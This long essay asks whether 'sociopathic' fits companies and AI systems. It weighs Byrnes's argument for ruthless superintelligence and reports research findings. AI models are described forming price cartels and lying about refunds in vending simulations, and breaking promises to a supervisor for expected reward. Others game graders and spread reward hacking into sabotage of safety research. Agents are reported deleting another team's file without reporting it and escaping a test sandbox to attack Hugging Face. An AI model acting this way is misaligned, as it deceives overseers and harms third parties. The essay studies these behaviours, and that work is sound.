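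"Callous" is a suitable word for such a judgement. "Sociopathic", taken as a diagnosis, also implies that the company is incapable of concern, which might excuse it. A critic who wants to blame Rio Tinto does better to say that it could have listened to its heritage staff but did not.

### Whether a company can answer to others

Morrison and colleagues would replace Shoemaker's test of feeling with a test of conversation. They begin with David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor who was seriously injured in April 2017 when security officers dragged him off a United Airlines flight. The airline at first tried to blame Dao, which made people angrier. People evidently expected United to respond to their indignation in a particular way, as they expect of one another.

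They draw on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea that people have authority to make claims on one another. Suppose that Jane tells John that he is harassing her. John might stop because he thinks that harassment is bad for society, or because he fears a complaint. But if he recognises Jane's authority, he stops because she, the person he is harassing, has a right to demand it. On this account, a company is a moral agent if it meets three conditions:

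1. **Attitude.** Other people can form attitudes such as resentment towards it.
2. **Address.** People can start a dialogue with it by expressing those attitudes.
3. **Authority.** It can treat other people's claims as reasons because of who makes them, consider its own conduct from their point of view, and respond by justifying itself or by making amends and changing.

Psychopaths can meet the first two conditions but fail the third, because they do not acknowledge anyone's authority. Morrison and colleagues think that a company might meet all three without any feelings. They reply to Shoemaker that nobody can be certain of another person's sincerity either, so a credible sign of it has to be enough for both people and companies. They also argue that some autistic people lack the usual emotional responses but fully acknowledge other people's claims, which suggests that the acknowledgement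 matters more than the feeling.

The second condition is more demanding for companies than for people. Anyone can speak to John, but a complaint can reach a company only through a channel such as a complaints desk, a court or social media. Everyone the company affects must have access to at least one channel, directly or through a representative, and the company must have a procedure for considering complaints when it makes decisions. Employing someone to read angry messages is not enough if that person has no way to pass them on. Rio Tinto had such a channel for the PKKP, and heritage staff passed on the group's request, but it had little effect on the people loading the explosives.

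On this account, a company that always justifies itself by its profits may be unable to recognise anyone else's authority, in which case it resembles a psychopath and is not a moral agent. Or it may be able to recognise that authority and choose not to, in which case it is acting immorally. Morrison and colleagues suggest observing the company's everyday procedures and culture to find out which. Evidence that it has ever changed a plan just because the people affected asked it to would point to the second possibility.

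Charities can have this problem as well as companies that seek profit. Morrison and colleagues imagine ImpactCo, a charity that runs excellent schools in poor countries and has a strong culture of protecting its own survival. When it learns that an employee has sexually abused children, it weighs justice for the children against the donations it might lose, and covers up the abuse. ImpactCo can reason about its goals and stick to its decisions, so it would count as an agent on List's account. But it fails the third condition because it considers the children only as a threat to its work.

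This account seems to let a company escape moral blame by closing its complaints desk, since a company that can no longer hear complaints would stop being a moral agent. One answer is tracing, on which the company is to blame for closing the desk because it was still a moral agent when it decided to do so. Another answer, from Morrison and colleagues, is that punishment does not depend on moral agency. People scold a dog to change its behaviour without supposing that it understands moral reasons, and courts can fine a company for the same purpose. A company that really could not recognise anyone's claims would then be excused from resentment, but a court could still fine it and a regulator could still require it to reopen the desk.

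## Whether the word fits an AI system

Rio Tinto's heritage staff failed to stop the blast at Juukan Gorge, but they were there to object. If a single AI system had planned the mine, ordered the explosives and scheduled the blast, there would have been nobody inside it to object. Its developers or the managers using it could have objected, but only if they had noticed what it was doing in time.

Schwenkenbecher argued against excusing companies, partly because their members' feelings can influence what the companies do. That argument doesn't apply to an AI system, which has no members. Any concern it shows for other people has to come from what its developers built into it or trained it to do. A developer may also run thousands of copies of one system, and if one copy overlooks a harm, the rest probably will too, whereas a company with a thousand employees usually has a few who would object.

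List, who defended the idea that companies are agents, compared them with AI systems in his 2021 article *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. Both are agents that pursue goals and affect society without being human, so he thinks they raise similar questions about responsibility. He tentatively concludes that an AI system could be a responsible moral agent on the same terms as a company, which would require it to make moral judgements and act on them. He also suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if engineers have designed them to work as moral agents or someone has accepted liability.

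The comparison is useful, but a company's employees can raise moral questions even if its procedures have no place for them. An AI system without procedures for considering moral questions would have nothing else to raise them. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are a less clear case because they can discuss right and wrong. They would meet List's condition only if the moral judgements they express also guided their actions.

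### Reward, policy and character

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. They then train it further, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward function scores the results. The finished model usually answers in the voice of a helpful character. A critic who calls the model sociopathic could mean the reward function, the policy the model has learned, or this character.

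Suppose an airline trains a chatbot to handle refund requests, and the reward function gives it a point for every conversation that ends without a refund. The reward function is only a rule, so it can't be callous, though the people who chose it might be. The rule also doesn't specify how the bot should avoid refunds, so a bot that finds customers a flight they like better could earn as many points as one that stalls until they give up.

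Training might also produce a better policy than the reward function requires. If none of the customers in training were entitled to a refund, the bot could have scored perfectly by learning to apply the airline's rules correctly. It would then pay customers who were entitled to refunds, although it had never been rewarded for doing so. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that training a system on reward does not show that it maximises reward when people use it. They also distinguish both training on reward and maximising it from the instructions a system receives in use. The airline could tell an ordinary language model to refuse refunds. The disregard for customers would then be in the airline's instruction and would end when the airline changed it.

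Customers see the character a bot presents, but what a character says is weak evidence about the policy that produces it. A bot that stalls customers may write that it is terribly sorry about their ruined holiday, which is rather like the charm of Cleckley's patients. Conversely, if a novelist asks a language model for a murderer's monologue, the murderer will be callous, but this reveals little about how the model treats the novelist.

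"Sociopathic" fits the policy best, because a policy is a set of dispositions that can be as stable as a person's. A policy doesn't need a memory of its past to have a character trait. A man who forgets every conversation as soon as it ends can still be reliably kind, and a policy that stalls a million customers in separate conversations treats them consistently, whether or not "callous" is the right word for it. Full agency may require more. Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that current models have psychological continuity only within a single conversation. She thinks that to be full agents they would need a memory that carries their beliefs and intentions forward, and a "stable personality frame", a core of preferences and higher-order goals that any later change has to fit.

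Sekatskaya also rejects the idea that a language model can't have anything like concepts or judgements because developers only trained it to predict words. That confuses the training objective with what the model learned in order to meet it. If predicting human writing well requires an internal state that works like the concept of honesty, then on her view the model has that concept. By the same reasoning, a model could have learned something that works like concern for others, or only how to sound concerned.

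### Byrnes's argument

The fullest case for using the word about AI is *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026), which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes published in February. ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. By a ruthless sociopath Byrnes means something that lies, cheats and steals whenever it benefits, and is indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies. He does not count someone who is kind to friends and cruel to enemies. His argument goes like this:

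1. An AI that could run innovative companies for years, or invent new sciences, would not do so by luck. Something must explain how it finds the right actions.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI searches for actions that will achieve a goal, or it imitates people who already know what to do.
3. Goal-directed search is ruthless by default.
4. Imitation is not, because the people it copies are not ruthless.
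5. Imitation cannot go far beyond what people have already done, so superintelligence will need search.
6. Superintelligence will therefore be ruthless unless somebody invents a way to prevent it.

Byrnes does not think today's language models are ruthless. He believes they owe nearly all their abilities to pretraining, which he regards as imitation. The AI he worries about would learn more like a brain, by reinforcement learning and planning, and he expects it to replace language models eventually. If developers instead made language models superintelligent, he thinks they would have to add so much goal-directed search that the result would be the same.

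In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter support part of the fourth premise. They argue that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction, and they answer six arguments to the contrary. But a system can be ruthless without being able to cause extinction, and an imitator can learn to copy swindlers and torturers because human writing includes their words.

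The third premise matters most. Byrnes calls search algorithms "ruthless-ifiers" because they turn mild aims into extreme ones. If an AI's objective is for a person to be happy, a thorough search for the surest way to achieve this will consider drugging the person by force. He says anyone who worked with such algorithms before language models took over will have seen this kind of behavior, and he cites a collection of cases that the AI company DeepMind published in 2020. He does not object to ruthless search in a program that plays chess or designs chips.

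His other example is that "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". This happens because developers can only penalise the lies they detect. Suppose they train a sales bot by reinforcement learning. A successful lie wins a sale worth 3 points, and the developers take away 20 points whenever they catch the bot lying. If they catch one lie in ten, lying gains 3 points and loses 2 on average, so training will encourage it. If they catch one in five, lying loses 4 on average and training will discourage it. The gain and the loss balance when the chance of detection is 3/20, or 15%.

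Lies will probably be harder to detect in some conversations than in others. If the bot can tell which, training will make it honest where inspectors have more than a 15% chance of catching a lie and dishonest where they have less, even though the developers wanted it not to lie at all. A penalty of 200 points would lower the threshold to 1.5%, which might be good enough for a bot that sells shoes, but training still wouldn't discourage lies that nobody could detect.

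Most people feel bad about some lies that nobody will ever discover. Their guilt acts as a penalty that doesn't depend on detection, so reporting a hidden leak was a good test of whether the chemical company Acme could feel guilt. Byrnes proposes a similar test for people. Alice, a retired hospice nurse, is snowed in with her dying daughter Beth, and nobody will ever know what she does. She could torture Beth out of curiosity, do the dishes, or comfort her. Byrnes predicts that more than nine in ten people in Alice's position would comfort Beth. He thinks evolution gave people social instincts that make them care in such cases, and that nobody yet knows how to give an AI the equivalent.

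### What his readers objected

People built a civilisation by searching for ways to achieve their goals, yet most of them are not sociopaths. Several readers of Byrnes's post thought this counted against his argument. He replies that people are an exception because evolution specifically shaped them to be one. That is a fair reply, but it means that ruthlessness depends on the goal of the search. The argument then rests on the claim that developers don't know how to specify a better goal, and further research could change that. Byrnes is working on this problem and thinks a solution probably exists.

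One reader doubted that the human solution was special. The reader argued that our ancestors needed allies, and allies were good at spotting fakes, so the easiest way to seem trustworthy was to be trustworthy. Someone who only pretended to care about their friends would have to keep up the pretense while hiding their real motives, and would eventually make a mistake. The reader thought that similar pressure on AI systems would have a similar result, especially since developers can inspect an AI's internal workings, which people can't do with one another.

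Byrnes thinks it is easy to keep two stories straight, as people do when they discuss a television programme's plot and then its actors. He says that lying wears most people out emotionally, but not sociopaths. He also doubts that inspection would help much. If developers delete an AI they have caught scheming and train another in the same way, they will get another schemer. If they instead train the AI until the warning sign disappears, they may only teach it to hide the sign. This seems too pessimistic about the first case, because developers who know that a method produces schemers have a strong reason to try a different one, and they can use inspection to tell whether it worked.

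Another objection, raised by a reader, concerns what a planning system maximises. The system can't compare plans by their real results, which haven't happened yet, so it compares them by its own estimate of how good they would be. That estimate could in principle depend on a concept such as keeping promises. The reader acknowledged that a long enough search may find plans that break a promise even though the system rates them highly for keeping it. But a planner that often misjudges plans in this way will also be bad at building bridges. Developers have to fix that problem to make the system useful at all, and the fix might also make it more honest, though nobody has shown that it would.

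Readers also criticized the choice between search and imitation. They argued that a model could start by imitating decent people and then learn to pursue goals as a decent scientist or entrepreneur does. One reader gave this a more than 50% chance of working if developers kept training the model's character as it learned.

Byrnes's answer depends on what happens when a system keeps learning for a very long time. He imagines people from a century before linear algebra trying to invent it in relays, with each person working for one hour and leaving notes for the next. He thinks they would fail however good the notes were, because absorbing the ideas in them would take much longer than an hour. A language model that invented a new field and kept it only in its notes would have the same trouble. It would need to keep changing its own weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training.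 Something would then have to determine which changes to keep, or mistakes would pile up. Byrnes thinks that this selection process would amount to an objective function, and that after enough changes the decency the model picked up from human writing would be diluted to nothing.

In a follow-up the next month, *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026), Byrnes argues that imitation can't supply this kind of learning. If a language model did keep learning, the learning would come from the program that kept retraining it. In his example, Joe spends a month studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. A model can imitate Joe before and after that month, but Byrnes doesn't think it can imitate how Joe changes in between, at least not well enough to learn a subject that nobody has written about.

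Byrnes isn't satisfied by the advice to keep training the model's character either. Such training works because, in human writing, people who say they will be honest usually are. If those promises had always come before lies, training a model to promise honesty would teach it to lie. Byrnes trusts this connection less the further a model drifts from human writing. But people change enormously over a lifetime of learning, and they judge much of what they learn by values they already hold. A model might do the same, and then learning would strengthen its character as often as it weakened it. Neither side can point to a system that has learned this way for long enough to tell.

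### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

Byrnes's fifth premise, that imitation can't go far beyond what people have done, is easier to test, especially in mathematics, where a proof is either new or it isn't. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* sorted AI's results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) wrote in August that language models could also prove difficult statements. But he doubted that they were better than all humans at all of mathematics because, given their speed, they would then have produced far more results.

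In October, OpenAI released 372 results in one day, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is infeasible to compute. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", which is built recursively and is unlike the codes researchers had been using. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the most famous conjecture about prime numbers.

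These proofs drew on earlier work. Moshkovitz complained that the Unique Games paper repeatedly named earlier works without explaining how they applied. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists who had heard rumours of the AI proof rushed to publish a milestone result of their own, so human experts were making progress too. Still, the new code is hard to describe as copied from people. If these models are imitators, imitation can achieve much more than Byrnes expected in February.

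Byrnes could answer that the models found the proofs by search. A finished proof doesn't show which part of a model's training made it possible. He has said he would perhaps be confused if later training produced answers that the pretrained model had almost no chance of finding, such as one in 10^100, however cleverly anyone sampled from it. The Riemann proof shows why this test is hard to apply. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. If a model got each line right with probability 0.9999, its chance of writing them all correctly in one go would be a decimal with more than 750 zeros after the point. But if it could check each line and retry the ones that failed, it would have to redo only about 1,740 of them. A real proof also needs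 a good plan, but checking can make it feasible to produce a proof that the model would almost never write in one attempt.

Checking and retrying is itself a search for something that meets a goal. A system can therefore imitate when it suggests next steps and search when it chooses among them, so the second premise is less of an either/or choice than it looks. If search is what took these models past human work, Byrnes's argument implies that they should be more ruthless than the models of a few years ago. That would be worrying, but people can check it by watching how the models behave.

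Mathematics can't settle whether the word fits an AI system, because searching for proofs harms few people. The closest equivalent to ruthlessness would be a system that tried to get the proof checker to accept something instead of proving the theorem. Aaronson notes that bugs in the proof checker Lean have allowed proofs that 0 = 1. He thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws, but he saw no sign that any had. Several AI results without a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, but none with a certificate had.

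Byrnes also has a stricter standard, which asks whether millions of language models, sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, would make the kind of progress that people have made since 30,000 BC. The proofs of 2026 don't meet this standard, because they answered questions that people had posed, using fields that people had created. But if this is the only standard that counts, we can learn very little from his argument about the AI systems that companies are likely to sell in the next few years, some of which may be dangerous long before they could meet it.

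### Machines that feel nothing

The Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks the trouble with AI is that it isn't conscious. In a *Wall Street Journal* essay quoted by Futurism, he writes that consciousness is one of the traits that evolved to make people empathetic, and that without it "we would necessarily be sociopaths". He proposes a reverse Turing test, in which a computer has to tell whether it is talking to a person or another computer. A machine that understood how conscious minds interact should pass.

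Graziano's reasoning depends on his theory of consciousness. In this theory, as PRISM's *Michael Graziano* summarises it, the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of that attention, and this model leads people to conclude that they have an inner experience. He thinks language models have some parts of this but lack a stable, automatic model of themselves. He thinks machines could become cooperative rather than just compliant if engineers gave them such models and an understanding of other minds.

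People who meet the criteria for psychopathy are conscious, so consciousness alone doesn't make someone kind. Understanding other minds isn't enough either, because a con artist needs that understanding as much as a nurse does and would easily pass the reverse Turing test. Graziano could reply that consciousness is still necessary, since nobody can care about a mind they don't know is there. But a system might represent other people's minds and give weight to what happens to them without feeling anything. On Graziano's own theory, consciousness comes from a kind of model that engineers could build, so they could follow the useful part of his advice, which is about what to build, without deciding whether the result has experiences.

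The philosopher Carissa Véliz also thinks that feeling is essential, but she concludes that algorithms are neither autonomous nor accountable. In *Moral Zombies* (2021) she compares algorithms to zombies, much as Leffler compares companies to them. She argues that nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without having felt pain. In her view, a value could only be an item on a list for an algorithm, perhaps with a number for its importance. Something that can't feel can't value anything, so it can't act for moral reasons.

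If Véliz is right, it is a mistake to call an AI system either sociopathic or kind, because it could never have had a conscience. Her view keeps the blame on the people who build and use these systems, which is one of her reasons for caring about the question. But it gives us no way to distinguish between two systems that treat people very differently. In the factory example, a program that gave full weight to the neighbours' losses would run the cleaner process B, while one that gave them no weight would run A. Véliz would say that neither program cares, but the difference between them would still matter to the neighbours.

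### What the word predicts

Sienicki and Sienicki think that psychological language can hide the cause of the danger. If people expect a dangerous AI to hate them, they may feel safe with one that shows no sign of hatred. It is more useful to ask how a system selects its actions, which actions it can take and what would follow from them. Their example is a system that resists being switched off. It need not fear death, and may resist because staying on makes it more likely to finish its task. It would then have no reason to resist if the task were complete or if another system could take over. Someone who thought of it as power-hungry would expect it to resist in those cases too.

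A sociopath is usually indifferent rather than hateful, so the word avoids the mistake of suggesting that an AI system hates people. But it also creates other expectations, and the example of the airline's refund bot shows how these differ from a plain description of a system that maximises one thing and gives another no weight.

| The refund bot... | If it maximises refusals and gives customers no weight | If it resembles a clinical psychopath |
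|---|---|---|
| finds a way to score higher that customers also like | It switches | It may not |
| faces a large and reliable penalty for lying | It stops lying | It may carry on |
| would gain nothing from a lie | It has no reason to lie | It may lie anyway |
| moves to a different job with a different metric | No prediction | It is callous there too |

In the first three situations, the plain description is the better guide to a system that actually maximises. The airline can also use it to work out what to change. A manager who believes the bot is a psychopath may give up on penalties and incentives, which are what would work. The plain description can also mislead, since a trained policy may not maximise anything, but it is clear what evidence would show that the description is wrong.

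Most people who call an AI sociopathic, including Byrnes, mean that it is clever and patient and gives no weight to anyone, not that it has the clinical condition. In the first three situations, using the word in this sense leads to the same conclusions as using the plain description. Byrnes could replace the word throughout his argument without changing the reasoning, though perhaps fewer people would read it.

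The last row differs from the others because the word adds a prediction there, in either sense. "Maximises refusals and gives customers no weight" describes how the bot does one job, but leaves open whether the same model would be careless with patients if a hospital used it to book appointments. Calling the model sociopathic means predicting that it would be, because a trait persists across situations. That prediction could easily be false. A model might disregard customers when handling refunds only because training rewarded it for doing so, much as Armstrong's students were ruthless only while they sat on an imaginary board. Testing the prediction requires training a model to disregard one kind of harm and then observing how it treats people on an unrelated task.

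## What AI systems do when scored on one number

A score can affect an AI system through training, which changes the system's policy, or only through an instruction, as when the airline tells its bot to refuse refunds. Researchers have studied both.

### Training on an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They wrote two versions of each message. Twenty simulated people with different personalities, all played by another language model, picked the version they preferred, and El and Zou trained the writing model on the winning version. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of both versions. The writing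 models had instructions to stay truthful, but the audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't compare them with the product descriptions or articles.

Training made the models more persuasive. With the second method, Llama's sales pitches beat those of the untrained Llama about 56% of the time. Real people agreed with the simulated ones, choosing the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to look for falsehoods and other harms in the messages. This is what it flagged before and after training with the second method:

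| Share of messages containing... | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation of a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in a campaign | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in a campaign | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

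One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing in Pakistan from 78 to 80.

Nine of the ten rates rose, most of them only slightly. El and Zou's most dramatic figure, a 189% increase in disinformation, is the change from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. On the same task, Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter. Qwen's misrepresentation of products rose from about nine pitches in 1,024 to thirteen, while its pitches won barely more often than before. El and Zou ran GPT-4o's checks three times and got similar results, so GPT-4o is consistent, but another thousand products might have given a different count.

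One would expect this pattern from training on a score that gives truth no weight. A false detail that makes a pitch more attractive helps it win, and training then reinforces whatever produced the pitch. Still, GPT-4o found no misrepresentation in about 98% of the trained models' sales pitches. A ruthless salesman would presumably have made up more, though El and Zou trained the models only briefly.

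### An instruction to make money

In Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, a model has to run a simulated vending business and make as much money as it can. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the model's bank balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs. The model has to deal with difficult suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The goal of making money comes from the model's instructions, although each model also brings habits from its earlier training.

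According to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these tactics, Opus 4.8 used only price fixing, and less often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then found that Claude Fable 5 had returned to some of the older tactics. It falsely told a supplier that another distributor was quoting a lower price, and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock. In a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

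Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessors, possibly because it lost more information from its memory. At its highest effort setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often. Its lower earnings therefore may not be a result of its better conduct.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a newer contest, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines on a simulated busy San Francisco street. The models could email one another under pseudonyms, and all three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed.

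Suppose customers on the street buy 90 bottles a day, always from the cheapest machine. If all three models keep the agreement, each sells 30 bottles and makes $19.50. If Sol charges a cent less, it sells all 90 and makes $57.60. A seller who gave promises no weight would do this without any ill will towards its rivals. The advantage wouldn't last, because the others could cut their prices too, and Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Sol's betrayal also benefited customers, who would have paid more under the agreement.

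It is hard to infer character from what a model does under an instruction like this. The students who played drug company directors in Armstrong's experiment also behaved ruthlessly in a role, and a model may treat a simulated business as a game in which bluffing is normal. But the role can't explain why Opus 4.8 didn't lie about refunds when earlier models did in the same test, so the difference must come from something in the models' training.

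### Training by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, developers usually score the model with an automated grader. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that tries to do what they intended behaves the same as one that only tries to get a high score. Similarly, it is hard to tell a factory manager who cares about the neighbours from one who only fears a fine.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of model by changing what a model believed about its grader. They generated thousands of fake memos, news articles and transcripts, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the opposite. The documents didn't describe how AI models behave,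 so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

Each copy then got a coding task and had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool. It could either keep the promise or break it to complete the task. The models came from early and late in a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The early model broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The late model broke its promise 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. In one example the researchers selected, the late model described its plan as "explicit deception" and went ahead with it.

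The metric in this experiment came from training, and more training made the model more sensitive to it. Late in training, the model that expected honesty to be rewarded kept its promise 91% of the time, so an observer who saw only that model would have thought it very trustworthy. This result is close to Byrnes's prediction that penalising lies teaches a system to avoid getting caught. It is less like clinical psychopathy, because psychopaths respond badly to penalties, while this model's behaviour closely followed the reward it expected.

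The fake documents may have had effects of their own. Both sets made the early model break its promise less often than before, perhaps because they drew its attention to honesty. But Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test, which tempted the models to falsify reports to a regulator. They also found that none of the other explanations they considered, such as the late model being better at learning from documents, accounted for the results.

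Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had come closer, in November 2025, to testing whether bad conduct in one job spreads to others. They taught a model ways to cheat on coding tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to do things the training had never rewarded, including cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage safety research. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

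When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the misconduct largely stopped spreading. This may be because a model that cheats against its instructions learns to act like a character who would do that, and human writing contains many such characters. The effect may not be completely reliable, since Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which training with such permission still had undesirable results.

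Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that other researchers had trained to cheat. They measured how far each model followed the grader's preference between two ways of writing a list in code, a choice with no right answer. Training to cheat made both models follow the grader's preference more, raising the measure from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

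### Why some traits spread in training

Nobody rewarded Anthropic's model for sabotage, so its developers need some other explanation of why sabotage became more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe how traits spread in a population. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with success ÷ average success

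where covariance is a measure of how far two things rise and fall together.

Suppose half of the refund bot's attempts during training are curt and half are polite. The curt ones earn 0.6 points on average and the polite ones 0.4. The covariance between curtness and score is 0.05. Dividing that by the average score of 0.5 gives 0.1, so the share of curt attempts should rise from 50% to 60%. If each style's share continues to grow in proportion to the points it earns, curt attempts will make up 69% after the next round. Real training updates are more complicated, but the principle is similar.

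The bot may have earned those points for something else it did in the curt attempts, such as checking the airline's rules first. Curtness would then spread because it accompanied something useful. The researchers simulated this with a simple policy that chose from a fixed list of actions. They kept the reward function the same and changed only how a trait correlated with the rewarded quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

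Callousness could spread this way without any developer rewarding it, but so could kindness, if the kind attempts were also the competent ones. The traits a model acquires therefore depend on both the reward function and which traits go with success in the model's early attempts. Those attempts come largely from the human writing it learned from.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues describe such pressures mathematically in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026). Their framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments. Suppose a developer has enough computing for 1,000 attempts. If they all take place in one environment, they can all reinforce a trick that works only there. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, only ten can reinforce each such trick, but all 1,000 can reinforce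 a habit that works everywhere.

Working out what the grader will reward is a habit that works everywhere, which may explain why it became stronger as o3's training went on. Varied training tasks normally stop a model from learning narrow tricks, but they may encourage this broader one. Honesty could also be a habit that works everywhere if graders were good enough at catching lies.

### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

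In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often different models cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and 25 scenarios in which an agent has an ordinary task to complete. The goal comes from an instruction, but any readiness to cheat comes from the model's earlier training. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the full range, which includes these results:

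| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The individual rates are uncertain, but chance could not explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be between 1.2% and 7.8%.

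Being good at pursuing goals does not seem to be enough to make a system ruthless. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available, yet it cheated least. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no relation between cheating and capability in its own tests, according to CyberScoop, and its researchers attributed the cheating to developers' training techniques. Cheating is still widespread, since AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports it in every one of the institute's capability evaluations.

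These results don't refute Byrnes, who was writing about future systems and allowed that somebody might find a way to prevent their ruthlessness. OpenAI and Anthropic may have found ways to prevent some of it in today's models. The o3 models that Højmark and colleagues tested had no safety training, so they are better evidence about what happens by default. Those models became more willing to break a promise for reward. The two sets of results suggest that reinforcement learning pushes models towards gaming their graders, and that developers can do a great deal to counteract this. They give much less support to the idea that training a model to score well inevitably makes it ruthless.

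A model that cheats in 0.8% of tests may be honest, or it may be good at noticing when it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues found that when they stated the grader's preference openly, some models, including GPT-5.5, treated the conflict between grader and user as a trap and so sided with the user.

An agent can cheat without being callous. If it fools an automatic scorer, it mainly deceives the people who set the task and may harm nobody else. But some of Gray Swan's scenarios involve other people. In one, an agent that needed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it. The other team's loss was a small-scale externality, because the agent's task counted the space freed but not the loss.

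In a more serious case outside the tracker, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym in July 2026 escaped from the test's closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the test's scorer. The agents could harm Hugging Face without being hostile to it, just as a mining company can do harm because it wants the ore.

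### Giving a model a psychopathy questionnaire

Some researchers have given AI models personality tests designed for people. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did so in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of whether models learn to misbehave from text about AI systems that misbehave. They trained several models from scratch to predict the next word. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on the ordinary text with about 1% of invented documents added, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

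The models then answered questions about what an AI assistant would do in a difficult situation, such as whether to make its successor loyal to itself or to its developers. Each question offered one good and one bad option. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for the model trained on text that said little about AI, 51% for the one given extra stories of bad AI systems, and 9% for the one given extra stories of good ones. The researchers had invented stories about situations like those in the questions, but the good stories also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on other questions, for which the researchers had written no stories.

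All the models had the same objective, predicting text, but they developed very different dispositions because their training data differed. Further training reduced these differences but didn't remove them. After that training, the model trained on extra stories of bad AI systems behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because it is easier to train a model out of behaviour it has learned clearly.

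Tice and colleagues also used TRAIT, a multiple-choice test of the "Dark Triad" (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy) and five ordinary traits. Each question has four answers, two expressing a high level of the trait and two a low level, and a model's score is the share of its answers that are high. The models' psychopathy scores varied with the texts they were trained on.

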